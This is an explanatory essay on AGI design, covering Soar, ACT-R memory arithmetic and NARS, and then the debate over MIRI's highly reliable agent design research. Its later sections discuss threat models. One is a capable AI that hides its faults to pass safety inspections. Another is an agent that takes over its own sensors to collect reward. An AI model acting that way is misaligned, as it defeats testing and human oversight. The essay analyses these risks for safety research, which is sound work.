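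The loosest designs borrow a single idea about the mind. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of many simple agents, each with its own job. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework based on this idea, in which specialised AI models communicate in ordinary language. The framework copies the division of labour but does not specify how each model works. It does not meet the definition of a cognitively inspired design, because its main parts are the AI models and the definition requires the main parts to come from a theory of human cognition. A definition loose enough to include it would also include nearly any program with a memory or a division into parts.

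### One decision in Soar

Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. Soar's developers began work in the early 1980s, and John Laird, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, has worked on it for about 40 years. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) explains how it works.

A Soar agent has a working memory, which contains its current situation and goals, and a long-term memory of if-then rules. It acts by choosing operators, which can be movements, such as lifting a block, or steps of thought, such as adding two numbers. All matching rules fire in parallel, whereas many rule-based programs pick one matching rule and carry it out. Together, the rules that fire supply the knowledge for choosing and carrying out an operator.

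The Soar manual uses an example with three blocks, A, B and C, on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. One decision cycle goes as follows:

1. **Input.** New information from the senses enters working memory, for example that all three blocks are on the table.
2. **Elaboration.** Some rules draw conclusions, such as that each block has nothing on top of it. Others propose operators, and here they propose six, since each block could go on either of the other two. A third group compares the proposals and records preferences, such as "this one is better than that one".
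3. **Selection.** When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure reads the preferences and picks an operator.
4. **Application.** Further rules carry out the chosen operator. If it moves B onto C, they record that B is on C and that C is no longer clear.
5. **Output.** Any commands go to the motor system, and the cycle starts again.

The program in the manual treats the six moves as equally good, so Soar picks one at random. If the program had no rules for evaluating the moves, Soar would have no basis for choosing between them, which is called an impasse. An impasse also occurs when no rule proposes an operator, or when the agent has chosen one, such as "fetch the cup", but has no rule for carrying it out.

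Soar responds to an impasse by creating a substate, a separate workspace for settling the undecided question. The agent uses the same decision cycle there. It can search its memory, or imagine each move and see where it leads. If it imagines the moves, it finds that after moving B onto C, one more move completes the tower, while moving A onto B first would take four moves in total because it would have to take A off again. It records a preference for moving B onto C, which resolves the impasse, and Soar deletes the substate.

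Before the details disappear, a process called chunking turns the result into a new rule. It works backwards through the rules that produced the preference and collects the facts they relied on from the original situation. These facts become the "if" part of the new rule, and the preference becomes the "then" part. In this example, if a block belongs directly on the bottom block of the tower and both are clear, the new rule might make the agent prefer to move it there. The next time this situation arises, the rule fires during elaboration and no impasse occurs, so the agent responds quickly instead of deliberating, much as a person does with practice.

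The substate also lets the agent respond to changes while it deliberates. If someone removes two of the blocks, the proposals to move them disappear and so does the impasse. If time is short, the agent can use rules in the substate to make an imperfect choice.

Chunking guarantees only that the new rule follows from the reasoning in the substate, and that reasoning may be wrong. In *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation system, a Soar agent consults a large language model at an impasse, and chunking then stores the advice as a permanent rule, even if the advice is wrong. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models earlier, to write Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary language.

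### ACT-R and the arithmetic of forgetting

The psychologist John R. Anderson and many colleagues developed ACT-R to model human behaviour, whereas Soar's designers want to build capable agents and take human behaviour as inspiration. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) shows how these aims affect the details. ACT-R's working memory consists of a few buffers that hold one item each, so an agent has to keep storing intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieving them. Soar's working memory has no limit, which makes it easier to build complex agents but harder to reproduce the way people lose track of things.

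A Soar agent can use a new rule immediately, whereas an ACT-R agent has to learn the same rule several times before it displaces older ones. Researchers trying to closely match how people learn procedures had to modify Soar so that it needed repetition too. Soar normally learns faster than people do, and an engineer has little reason to slow it down.

The best-known part of ACT-R is its rule for how available a memory is. Each fact in long-term memory has a number called its base-level activation, which depends on when the agent has used it:

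B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since each use, d is the rate of decay, and ln is the natural logarithm. The usual value of d is 0.5, so each use contributes 1 divided by the square root of the time since it. Suppose an agent used a telephone number 4 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago. The more recent use contributes 1/√4 = 0.5 and the older one contributes 1/√100 = 0.1, so the activation is ln(0.5 + 0.1), or about −0.51.

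Activation determines whether the agent can retrieve a fact and how long that takes. With a retrieval threshold of −1, the agent can still recall the number now. After another 100 seconds without use, the contributions fall to about 0.098 and 0.071, which lowers the activation to about −1.78, and the agent can no longer recall the number. Another use would raise the activation above the threshold again.

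In ACT-R, memories fade more slowly as they age, so something learned years ago can still be retrieved. At first the recent use counts five times as much as the older one, but 100 seconds later, only about 1.4 times as much. Under exponential decay, the kind found in radioactive materials, the ratio would never change. If each trace lost half its strength every 10 seconds, the newer one would be nearly 800 times as strong as the older one.

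Soar's designers later adopted activation from ACT-R, and both architectures now use it to choose among facts in long-term memory. The resemblance between the two is therefore weaker evidence that they match the true structure of the mind than it would be if their designers had worked independently.

### A memory rule with two justifications

Psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's experiments in the 1880s that forgetting is fast at first and then slow. Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when relearning them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, show that a power curve fits these results well, while an exponential curve fits them badly. After T hours, the saving is about 47.56 × T^(−0.126) per cent, which gives 48% after an hour, 32% after a day and 21%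 after 31 days.

A designer could copy this pattern, but Anderson had proposed another way to arrive at it, called rational analysis. The theorist specifies what a mental system is for and what environment it works in, derives the best behaviour under a few assumptions about the effort involved, and compares the result with what people do. The purpose of memory is to supply what a person needs now. No system can keep an enormous store of items instantly available, so an ideal memory would give priority to the items the person is most likely to need.

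Anderson and Schooler call this likelihood the need probability. An ideal memory considers items in order of need probability and stops when the next one isn't worth the effort. If checking an item takes 1 unit of effort and finding the right one is worth 20, the search should stop when the need probability falls below 5%. Some failures to remember therefore result from a sensible policy, since searching further would on average take more effort than it was worth.

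Anderson and Schooler studied how need probability depends on past use by analysing words in *New York Times* headlines, words that adults said to children, and the senders of Anderson's email from 1985 to 1989. Each appearance of a word or name places a demand on someone's memory, so its history can be used to estimate how likely it is to be needed again. The chance that an item would reappear depended on how often and how recently it had appeared, and these relationships had the same form as those in human memory. It matters that the measurements came from real sources unrelated to memory experiments, because a theorist could always invent an environment in which human forgetting would be ideal.

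*Recency and Context*, a related analysis, adds the present situation to the history of use. A person who has just mentioned a canoe probably needs the river meaning of "bank". Bayes' rule combines history and context by multiplying odds, which is the same as adding their logarithms. ACT-R does this by adding a contribution from the context to the base-level activation. Leaving aside a scaling constant, the odds that the telephone number above is useful now are 0.6 to 1, a probability of 37.5%. If the present context is three times as likely when the agent needs the number as when it doesn't, the odds rise to 1.8 to 1 and the probability to about 64%. Activation rises from −0.51 by ln(3) to about 0.59, which is ln(1.8).

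So the same mechanism belongs both in a model of human memory and in a design derived from probability theory and cost-benefit analysis. Anderson and Schooler claim only that whatever memory does parallels a correct statistical inference, not that the brain carries out explicit statistics.

The agreement has limits. People who study something twice and face a test much later often remember more if the two sessions were far apart. The simple activation formula predicts the opposite, because for a given time since the second session, an earlier first session always contributes less. Anderson and Schooler found that need probability in the world also depends on the pattern of past appearances, as well as their number and recency. The formula with a single fixed decay therefore only approximates the human data and the ideal.

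### NARS and rationality without enough time

Wang's own AGI project, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), is harder to classify. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Wang defines AGI as computer systems "that follow roughly the same principles as the human mind". He doesn't expect these systems to behave like people, because behaviour also depends on a system's body, initial motives and experience.

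The main principle is that intelligence means adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited processing power, must answer before it has considered everything relevant, and must accept questions and evidence that nobody anticipated. It can still be rational in a relative sense if it makes the best use of what it has.

NARS measures its beliefs by the evidence for them. Suppose it has seen four swans and three of them were white. For the belief that swans are white, the total evidence w is 4 and the positive evidence w⁺ is 3. NARS stores two numbers:

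frequency = w⁺ / w = 3/4 = 0.75

confidence = w / (w + k) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

The constant k, here 1, sets how many further observations the system considers when measuring a belief's stability. After one more swan, the frequency will be 3/5 = 0.6 if the swan is not white and 4/5 = 0.8 if it is. The gap of 0.2 equals 1 minus the confidence. With 300 white swans out of 400, the frequency is still 0.75 but the confidence is about 0.998, and one more swan would hardly change the frequency. A single white swan gives a frequency of 1 with a confidence of only 0.5.

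If a second, independent source reports one white swan out of four, NARS pools the evidence and gets four out of eight. The frequency falls to 0.5, but the confidence rises to about 0.89 because the system now has more evidence, even though the sources disagree. Confidence never reaches 1, so further evidence can revise any belief of this kind.

These numbers are closely related to probabilities. When a decision requires a single figure, NARS calculates confidence × (frequency − 0.5) + 0.5, which gives 0.7 for the first four swans. A Bayesian who began as if they had already seen half a white swan and half a non-white one would also get 0.7, from (3 + 0.5) / (4 + 1). The two methods agree exactly for simple counting like this, but the agreement does not extend to the whole system, because Wang does not require all of NARS's beliefs to fit into one consistent set of probabilities. Checking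 them for consistency would take more time and knowledge than the system has.

Wang lists NARS and AIXI together as projects that seek general principles of rationality. But he told Muehlhauser that they are fundamentally different, that NARS does not approximate AIXI, and that AIXI is not intelligent by Wang's definition, because it assumes unlimited resources. On this view, a theory for an agent with infinite time addresses a different problem, and adapting it to a real computer is the wrong way to start.

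NARS therefore has a norm, but it does not meet the requirement set for normative designs in the previous section. Although its measure of evidence is exact, its overall standard, making the best use of available knowledge and resources, is not precise enough for anyone to check whether NARS satisfies it. Bounded optimality at least specifies what the best program for a given machine would be. Wang acknowledges that critics find his conception of AGI vague and not fully formalised. NARS is best described as a cognitively inspired design that he defends on normative grounds.

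### One principle or many

NARS relies on one kind of reasoning for everything. In *Competing Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Florka (2023) calls such designs single-principle systems because they try to solve a wide range of problems with one rational principle or method of learning. Multiple-principle systems combine several distinct techniques in one agent. Florka considers these more promising and offers Soar as the main evidence, since it began as a single-principle system and became a multiple-principle one.

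Soar went through eight major versions between 1982 and 2007, all of which stored long-term knowledge only as rules and learned only by chunking. Its early developers thought one learning mechanism was enough because variety in what it learned could come from the problems the agent solved. *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2008) explains why they changed their approach.

Chunking could do nearly everything in principle, but some of it was very awkward. To memorise that Ann Arbor is in Michigan, an agent had to interrupt its work and deliberately create an impasse so that chunking could turn the fact into a rule, which then responded only to an exact match. The developers added a semantic memory, which stores facts directly and finds them from partial clues, and an episodic memory, which records snapshots of the agent's experience. They added reinforcement learning because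 chunking can only create rules after an impasse, whereas learning from reward has to adjust existing preferences after every decision. They also added visual imagery, which solved some spatial problems orders of magnitude faster than symbols alone and let an agent work out which capital letters are symmetrical about a vertical line.

Laird attributed the delay of nearly 20 years in studying these abilities to the fact that "our architectures are prisoners of the tasks we study". Most of the tasks had been short, like those used in psychology laboratories, and an agent needs little personal history to do them. The single principle had seemed sufficient partly because nobody had tested it on the things it did badly.

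Soar's history supports Florka's claim that a single principle can run into practical limits, but one example is not enough to show that the limits are unavoidable, because a different principle might have lasted longer. The additional parts also did not make Soar generally intelligent. Two of the additions in the 2008 paper, emotion and the automatic formation of new concepts from perception, had not become standard parts of the architecture by 2022. That year Laird rated Soar on 15 abilities and judged that it had eight, partly had five and lacked two (a sense of self and a base of common sense). He still felt that essential elements were missing. A Soar agent cannot start with some innate knowledge and develop by itself into one capable across many tasks.

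Ben Goertzel's OpenCog was built around many principles from the start. Several methods work on one large shared graph of knowledge, including a probabilistic logic, an evolutionary search for useful programs and a system that allocates attention much as a market allocates money. Goertzel hopes that when one method gets stuck, another will help. Wang says that coordinating the parts is difficult in designs like this. For unified designs such as NARS, it is unclear whether one technique can be extended far enough.

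The number of principles in a design is a poor guide to whether it is normative or cognitively inspired. AIXI and the original Soar each had a single principle, but AIXI's came from decision theory and Soar's from a theory of human problem-solving. A bounded-optimal program might have dozens of specialised parts if that were the best use of its machine.

### Where the line falls

The two kinds of design are easier to tell apart by what their builders would count as a mistake. If an ACT-R model of the gynaecologists from the first section usually gave the correct answer, a psychologist would conclude that the model was wrong and change it, whereas the builders of a normative design would be satisfied with that answer.

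This test clearly puts ACT-R and the Monte Carlo version of AIXI on opposite sides, but Soar is harder to classify. Laird wrote in 2008 that human abilities inspired Soar's new parts, but that the primary goal was to make it able to do more. Its developers keep a human feature only if it helps an agent with its tasks, and they dropped the limits of working memory for this reason. Soar also has a normative part, since its reinforcement learning adjusts preferences to maximise expected reward. This part affects a decision only when the other preferences leave it open, so a programmer can forbid collisions from the beginning and let the agent learn the rest. Soar still counts as cognitively inspired because its overall organisation comes from a theory of the mind. But the definition depends on which parts are the main ones, and it sets no exact point at which adding normative parts would change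 the classification.

Nobody can tell the two approaches apart by examining a mechanism on its own, either. An engineer who found the activation formula in an unfamiliar program could not tell whether its author had copied it from psychology or derived it from statistics about what people need to remember. The difference would appear only when the program moved to a new environment. Suppose it worked in a tax office, where last April's forms are most useful the following April. A designer who had copied human forgetting would have no reason to alter the formula, since people still forget in the same way, but one who had derived it would measure the new pattern of demand and replace the steady decay with a formula that allowed for the yearly cycle. The second designer would also respond to cheaper computing. If the cost of checking an item fell from 1 unit to 0.01, the search should continue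 until the need probability fell below 0.05% instead of 5%, and the machine should forget far less than a person does.

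## The argument for a normative design first

In the tax office example, the designer who derived the memory rule knew why it worked, and therefore when to change it. People who favour a normative design for the first AGI want its builders to understand the whole machine in this way. They think the builders should know how an agent ought to reason and decide before they build one that may be impossible to correct.

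MIRI developed this argument in the most detail. Its research programme, highly reliable agent design (HRAD), aimed to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and in a principled way, leaving efficiency for later. AIXI is close to what MIRI had in mind, but MIRI thought it unsatisfactory, partly because AIXI is modelled as separate from its environment.

Outsiders found it hard to say exactly why MIRI considered this work so important. Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety research at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded MIRI, spent more than 100 hours with colleagues trying to write the reasons down. The version that Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, found most compelling goes like this:

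1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and many plausible systems will reach a point after which people cannot intervene.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Designers should therefore find the description before they build the system.

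Nate Soares of MIRI called this a decent summary, though he reworded the claim about minor mistakes. The argument depends on the general value of understanding a machine before relying on it, rather than on any particular failure. Dewey compares HRAD to basic science, which has often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted.

This argument supports having a theory first. It supports a normative design only if the builders base the machine on that theory. A team could study the theory for years and still train a neural network in the usual way.

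### Could people still correct it?

MIRI expects only one chance, for the reasons given in the first section. Dewey agrees that some advanced systems will pass a point where nobody can intervene, but he doubts that designers will reach it without warning. If ignorance about reasoning exposes them to many unforeseen problems, some will probably appear in earlier, weaker systems, where people can study them.

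The usual reply is that a capable system may hide its faults. MIRI argued in 2014 that an AGI's usefulness depends on how well it models its surroundings, which include its programmers. Such a system can choose actions to influence what its programmers believe. If passing a safety inspection helps it reach its goal, it may make itself look safer than it is. A weaker system could not do this well, so testing one would not reveal the problem.

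Dewey accepts that some failures will stay hidden in this way, and that early failures might be too rare or come too late, or that researchers might not connect them with a missing theory. He still thinks it more likely that some informative failures will come early than that all of them will come only once the systems are dangerous. The deception argument concerns one class of failure, so it doesn't really contradict him, but it does mean that a clean record in tests is weaker evidence about a system that can model its testers.

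*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) summarises a broader objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker. He reasons that people clever enough to design an advanced AI would be clever enough to test it, and that an AI intelligent enough to cause a catastrophe would understand the nuances of its instructions. MIRI's 2014 article answers the second point by arguing that if programmers translate their wishes badly into code, the system will pursue what the code specifies, even after it has learned enough psychology to know what they meant.

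### Would designers without a theory make many mistakes?

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) supports this premise with an experiment in which an evolutionary search had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. But the search turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the features its designers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that no amount of testing is enough for a machine that might find strategies its programmers never imagined. The programmers also need to understand exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why this system should solve it. They cannot explain why a system works before it exists, but they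 can start to define the problem now.

Chess shows what such a definition provides. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas no move follows necessarily from a position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to list every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then work backwards. Suppose White can either capture a rook or retreat. After the capture, Black has one reply that gives checkmate, while after the retreat every continuation is a draw. A player following a rule of thumb that counts captured pieces would take the rook, but working backwards shows that White should retreat, because Black would answer the capture with checkmate.

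No computer can list every continuation of a full game of chess, but Shannon's description defines a good move, so a programmer can ask how closely a shortcut approximates it. Soares and Fallenstein want the same kind of foundation for general intelligence. They acknowledge that engineers have often built things before anyone understood the theory, and claim only that certain insights must come first when mistakes can kill people.

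MIRI's best-known illustration is about rockets. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015), a post on MIRI's research, describes an imaginary civilisation that learns to fly before it discovers calculus or the laws of planetary motion. With enough money and enough failed launches, its engineers might get a vehicle into space. But they would miss the Moon if they simply pointed the vehicle at it, because the path there is curved and they could not calculate it.

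Yudkowsky turned the idea into a fictional dialogue, which MIRI published in 2018. Beth, a theorist, is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere. Alfonso, a sceptic, objects that nobody will fire spaceplanes out of cannons. Beth agrees, but is alarmed that nobody can solve the cannonball problem, because she thinks anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find it easy. Alfonso also suspects Beth of wanting mathematical certainty about a messy world. Beth replies that she is trying to raise the chance of success from roughly zero, not from 99% to 100%.

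Logical uncertainty, the problem that logical induction addresses, is one of the simplified problems MIRI studies to improve its basic understanding of agents. Its researchers object that the standard theory of rational agents can't describe any agent that someone could build. They aren't worried that an AI will cause a disaster by misjudging whether a 300-digit number is prime.

The 2015 post also proposes a benchmark, which is whether anyone could program an extremely powerful computer with an internet connection, an automated factory and a great deal of money to reliably make as much diamond as possible. Rewarding it for observing diamond would not work, because a capable agent could get the reward by taking control of its own sensors. The goal has to refer to diamond in the world, perhaps as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. But if the machine's best model of the world is written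 in terms of quantum physics, the programmers need a way to find the atoms in that model. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem ontology identification, and it arises even for diamond, which is much easier to define than human welfare.

One reader of the post compared MIRI to tenth-century Chinese philosophers using their knowledge of fire arrows to do safety research on the Saturn V, the rocket that took people to the Moon. A defender answered that MIRI's work was more like Chinese mathematicians studying calculus and gravity, which would have been hard but much easier than engineering a safe Saturn V centuries in advance. This is a fair answer to the charge that the work is premature, but it does not show that intelligence has anything like calculus, a question for the next section. The post also concedes that early rocket theorists might have wasted their time on the aether or Aristotle's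 physics.

The rocket analogy also works best if nobody can learn from failed flights. Engineers who saw their ships reach orbit but keep missing the Moon could hire mathematicians then. That would be a reasonable plan if crews survived the failures and the mathematics could be finished before the next launch. So the analogy doesn't independently support the claim that theory must come first, because it relies on the earlier premise that people may be unable to correct an advanced AI.

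Today's trained systems give some evidence of how many mistakes designers make without a theory, since nobody derived these systems from a satisfying description of reasoning. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. It also says that this improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes, and that the models are still not fully protected against inputs designed to make them misbehave. Designers without a theory do seem to make many mistakes, but they also correct many of them. The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that the mistakes they miss will be dangerous.

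### Are small mistakes catastrophic?

Dewey takes his main objection to this premise from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. Christiano compares the right interpretation of human preferences to the centre of a large crater. A system that starts anywhere inside the crater interprets those preferences somewhat wrongly, but accurately enough to ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating the answer. The user's corrections then bring it closer to the centre. On this view, designers only have to get the system into the crater, which requires far less precision than hitting the Moon.

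Soares's revised premise is that many early design mistakes that look small make the resulting system extremely difficult to align. His example is from the early 1970s, when the programming language C's designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the beginning. If the marker is missing or comes too late, a program may copy past the space set aside for the text, which an attacker can exploit. The choice was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

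This small decision became hard to reverse because so much other software depended on it. But programmers had decades to find and repair the resulting flaws one by one, and the world survived them. The example supports the claim that early design choices matter, but supports the claim about catastrophe only if programmers would not have as much time to repair an AGI.

Soares also conceded more than Dewey's version of the argument suggests. He did not think AGI code had to be free of bugs or proven safe before it was worth running. If a design had a serious flaw, he thought the most likely result was that the system would not work. He also thought it likely that the system would be obviously misaligned, so the developers would know not to use it but might be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. A careful team in that position would not cause a catastrophe itself, but there would still be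 danger from faults it missed or from another team less willing to stop.

The chance of catastrophe depends heavily on these details, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a design involves 20 independent decisions, each with a 5% chance of a mistake. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If nobody corrects the mistakes and every one is catastrophic, that is also the chance of catastrophe. If only one mistake in ten puts the system outside Christiano's crater, the chance falls to 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. If the developers also correct half of the mistakes before they use the system, it falls to about 5%. A 5% chance of global catastrophe would still justify a lot of research, but it makes a much weaker case that only a complete theory could make AGI safe enough to build.

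### Why this kind of understanding?

Dewey agrees that people should be very worried if they have no description of an advanced AI that makes them confident in its alignment, but he doubts that the description has to be the kind HRAD seeks. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, collected intuitions from both sides of this question. She describes a dispute between "principled" AGI, based on theories similar to probability theory, and "messy" AGI, which developers find by training or brute-force search.

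When a concept such as free will seems paradoxical, proponents of normative design try to identify the mental procedure that makes it seem so, and often the paradox disappears. They think AI researchers tend instead to build systems to handle problems the researchers still don't understand. For example, a team might train a neural network to guess which mathematical statements are true. Even if the network guesses well, its developers will know no more than before about how an agent ought to reason when it hasn't finished a calculation.

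The most important intuition is that a clear normative procedure for intelligence would give designers a reason to expect alignment that did not depend entirely on the machine's past behaviour. Shannon's way of working backwards in chess is an idealised version of what a person does when planning a move. If a program retreats instead of capturing a rook, its designer can explain that the capture would have allowed checkmate, and a person could have retreated for the same reason. If designers had an equally clear procedure for all of intelligence and programmed a machine to help people, they could check each kind of step by imagining themselves in the machine's position, trying to help. That check would be their reason to expect alignment. Without such a procedure, they would need some other reason, and people with this intuition find it hard to think of one.

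Supporters of a normative design also expect simple rules of good reasoning to work where nobody can check the results. Scientists, for example, make predictions about distant galaxies using rules they learned closer to home. Developers could instead search for any program that does well on small tasks and hope it also does well on large ones, but that program might be pursuing a goal of its own.

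The intuition about reasons is attractive but incomplete, because a clear explanation of each step shows that the machine is reasoning well towards its goal, not that the goal is right. The designers must still supply the values separately, as with any normative design. Also, being unable to easily imagine another reason for confidence is weak evidence that there isn't one. As an alternative, Dewey proposes training a system to reason in steps that people would take themselves or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed.

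People also disagree about how much theory has to come first. *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* describes a plan, which it calls "Normative AI", to solve all the relevant philosophical problems ahead of time and code the solutions into the AI. This plan requires far more than the norms of belief and choice that define a normative design here. Soares and Fallenstein would solve only what a minimal reliable system requires and use that system to help with the rest. They think one could safely ask a machine for better approximations to Bayesian inference, because people know what Bayesian inference is. Before probability theory existed, asking for "good ways to revise your confidence" would have been much riskier, because nobody could have said exactly what they were asking for.

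### Building one agent or predicting all of them

By 2022 people had defended HRAD on so many grounds that its supporters and critics were often discussing different claims. Rice and Manheim distinguish four arguments for it.

The most modest argument, incidental utility, is that HRAD teaches us something useful about AI safety, such as how a flawed decision procedure might fail. This can be true even if other research is more useful. If any of the other three arguments is right, HRAD is the top priority and alignment has little or no chance without it.

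The argument from deconfusion is that researchers must become less confused about agents and reasoning before they can align an advanced AI. They do not need an exact theory. Clearer concepts might be enough to help them recognise safety problems or see what alignment requires. Critics reply that research on machine learning or human psychology could also reduce the confusion.

Precise specification requires a theory exact enough for people to build an agent from the ground up and understand how it reasons. Abram Demski of MIRI has said he expects this to be possible at some point. The prediction argument requires a theory that can roughly predict what any agent will do, including one whose workings nobody understands.

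Rice and Manheim express the difference between specification and prediction in logical notation. Let P(x) mean that we can understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how the AI system x will act. To build an understood agent, we need a theory that makes this statement true:

∃x P(x), or "there is at least one system x that we understand"

To predict every agent, we need a theory that makes a much stronger statement true:

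∀x P(x), or "we understand every system x"

Anyone who knows Shannon's method can write a simple chess program and explain all its moves, but that knowledge isn't enough to predict which move a neural network trained on millions of games will play. A normative design for the first AGI requires only a theory with this kind of limited scope, because its builders can choose a system that the theory covers.

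Researchers told Dewey that it would be extremely difficult to relate today's leading AI systems to a complete set of axioms. This difficulty is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to predict every agent, but much less serious for a team that plans to build a different kind of system. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction argument, although critics seemed to attribute it to them. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, does defend it. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict the behaviour of a gas without calculating the motion of every particle.

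However, the easier goal, building an agent that its builders understand, helps only if they finish before someone else builds a dangerous system that they do not understand. Otherwise, they will have to deal with that system, and their theory of their own agent may be of little help in understanding it.

A theory might also be useful without describing a whole agent. Kaj, a commenter on Dewey's article, compared HRAD to temporal logic, which programmers use when several processes share data. They can state a requirement such as "any process that asks for access will eventually get it" and check whether a design meets it. The logic doesn't cover the user interface or the program's memory needs. HRAD might likewise supply exact requirements for certain parts of an AGI. This would fall short of a normative design unless those were the AGI's main parts, but it could still prevent some of the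 mistakes that worry MIRI.

### From 20% to 10%

Dewey thought that even if HRAD research became very mature and people did relatively little other alignment research, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned systems around the time when advanced AI first became possible.

Dewey's main reason was a lack of precedents. He could not find a case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it, or to design a system that avoided the problem. AIXI was the obvious candidate, and two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but MIRI was promising much more than inspiration. He also worried that a practical system could only approximate the axioms, and that the approximation might lose the properties that made them desirable. The Monte Carlo version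 of AIXI, for example, came with a weaker guarantee about its predictions than AIXI itself.

Soares answered that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that the field already used. He preferred to compare HRAD to the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, and pointed out that Bayesian justifications are useful in machine learning. This makes it more plausible that some theory of reasoning will be useful, but it does not answer Dewey's point about complete descriptions, because a Bayesian justification for one method does not completely describe an AI system. Later experiments have not shown that such a description is useful either, since the infra-Bayesian agents in the second section have only faced problems with two levers.

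Few AI researchers supported HRAD, which Dewey took as further evidence against it. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of the papers, and had consulted its own technical advisers. Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risks compared with other technical work. Dewey did not think unfamiliarity explained the lack of support, because the reviewers described the papers accurately and some thought parts of the work novel and impressive. But he did not treat the lack of support as decisive, because few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he believed was a very significant advance in philosophy. A commenter added that all four technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, and might share a blind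 spot. Another replied that one of the advisers, Christiano, had started out pursuing MIRI's approach.

The estimate fell to about 10% when Dewey allowed for other alignment research, which he expected to make HRAD unnecessary in about half the cases where it would otherwise have helped. He considered this lower figure the relevant one for decisions. He had most hope for training systems to reason as people do, and to consult people when a situation was unfamiliar or a mistake could do great harm. One commenter warned that this approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that it was concrete enough to criticise, since he was already writing code, and that many of its problems would come up in MIRI's approach too. For example, idealised methods of prediction such as logical induction have reliability problems similar to those of machine learning.

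A 10% chance is not a reason to abandon a research programme when the stakes are this high. Dewey wanted Open Philanthropy to support some HRAD work, partly because few others would, and thought MIRI was about the right size to continue it. Another commenter argued from the same figure that everyone available should work on a problem with a 10% chance of being decisive. Neither position fits MIRI's view that catastrophe is very likely without significant progress on HRAD. That view depends on the alternatives being nearly hopeless, which may be where Dewey and MIRI disagreed most.

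### The cost of safety and the risk of helping everyone

Wei Dai, an independent thinker who has worked on decision theory, doubts that an aligned AGI can keep up with its rivals. Human values are complicated, so a machine that serves them will be more complicated than one with a simple goal. It needs a human overseer or an elaborate process for working out what people value, and its developers have to design, maintain and protect this component. Each new version could also fail to preserve the alignment of the last. A competitor who doesn't care about safety doesn't have to deal with any of these problems.

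Some of this applies to any aligned AI. Dai is also sceptical of Christiano's hope of turning whatever methods work best into equally powerful aligned ones. But a normative design has an extra handicap. If a rival discovers that an opaque neural network does something extremely well, a team that insists on understanding its own system has to find out why the network works before copying it, or do without it.

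MIRI's supporters have two answers. The first is the hope that deeper understanding will produce better AI, as Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect gave researchers better tools for reasoning about causes. A participant in the discussion of Dewey's article complained that MIRI had not given good arguments for expecting this. The second is that a safe AGI need not outperform other systems at everything. It might be enough to lead in a few areas that matter most and use that lead to stop others from building dangerous systems. The team must still reach this lower target first, so Legg's objection about speed still applies.

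Dai's other objection, as Rice and Manheim report it, is that HRAD may do net harm if it speeds up AI in general and leaves less time for alignment. He gave this as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein tried to avoid the problem by choosing topics that would be useful for aligned systems in particular. According to MIRI's 2014 article, mathematical models of ideal reasoning are probably not necessary for building AGI but may well be necessary for making it safe, which gives some reason to think this approach could work.

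Soares conceded to Dai that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably bring AGI closer. But he preferred ten years that ended with practical systems on solid foundations to twenty years, 19 of them spent on hacks and the last on patches. This preference is reasonable if the ten years produce those foundations and people use them. A half-finished theory would shorten the time available without making AGI safer.

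HRAD has difficulty answering both objections at once. A theory that makes AI much better would help a careful team compete, but it would also help the other teams once they learned of it. If the theory contributed nothing to performance, it would be safe to publish but would leave the careful team behind. The best case would be a theory that helps mainly with aligned designs and makes them only slightly less efficient, but nobody has shown that such a theory exists.

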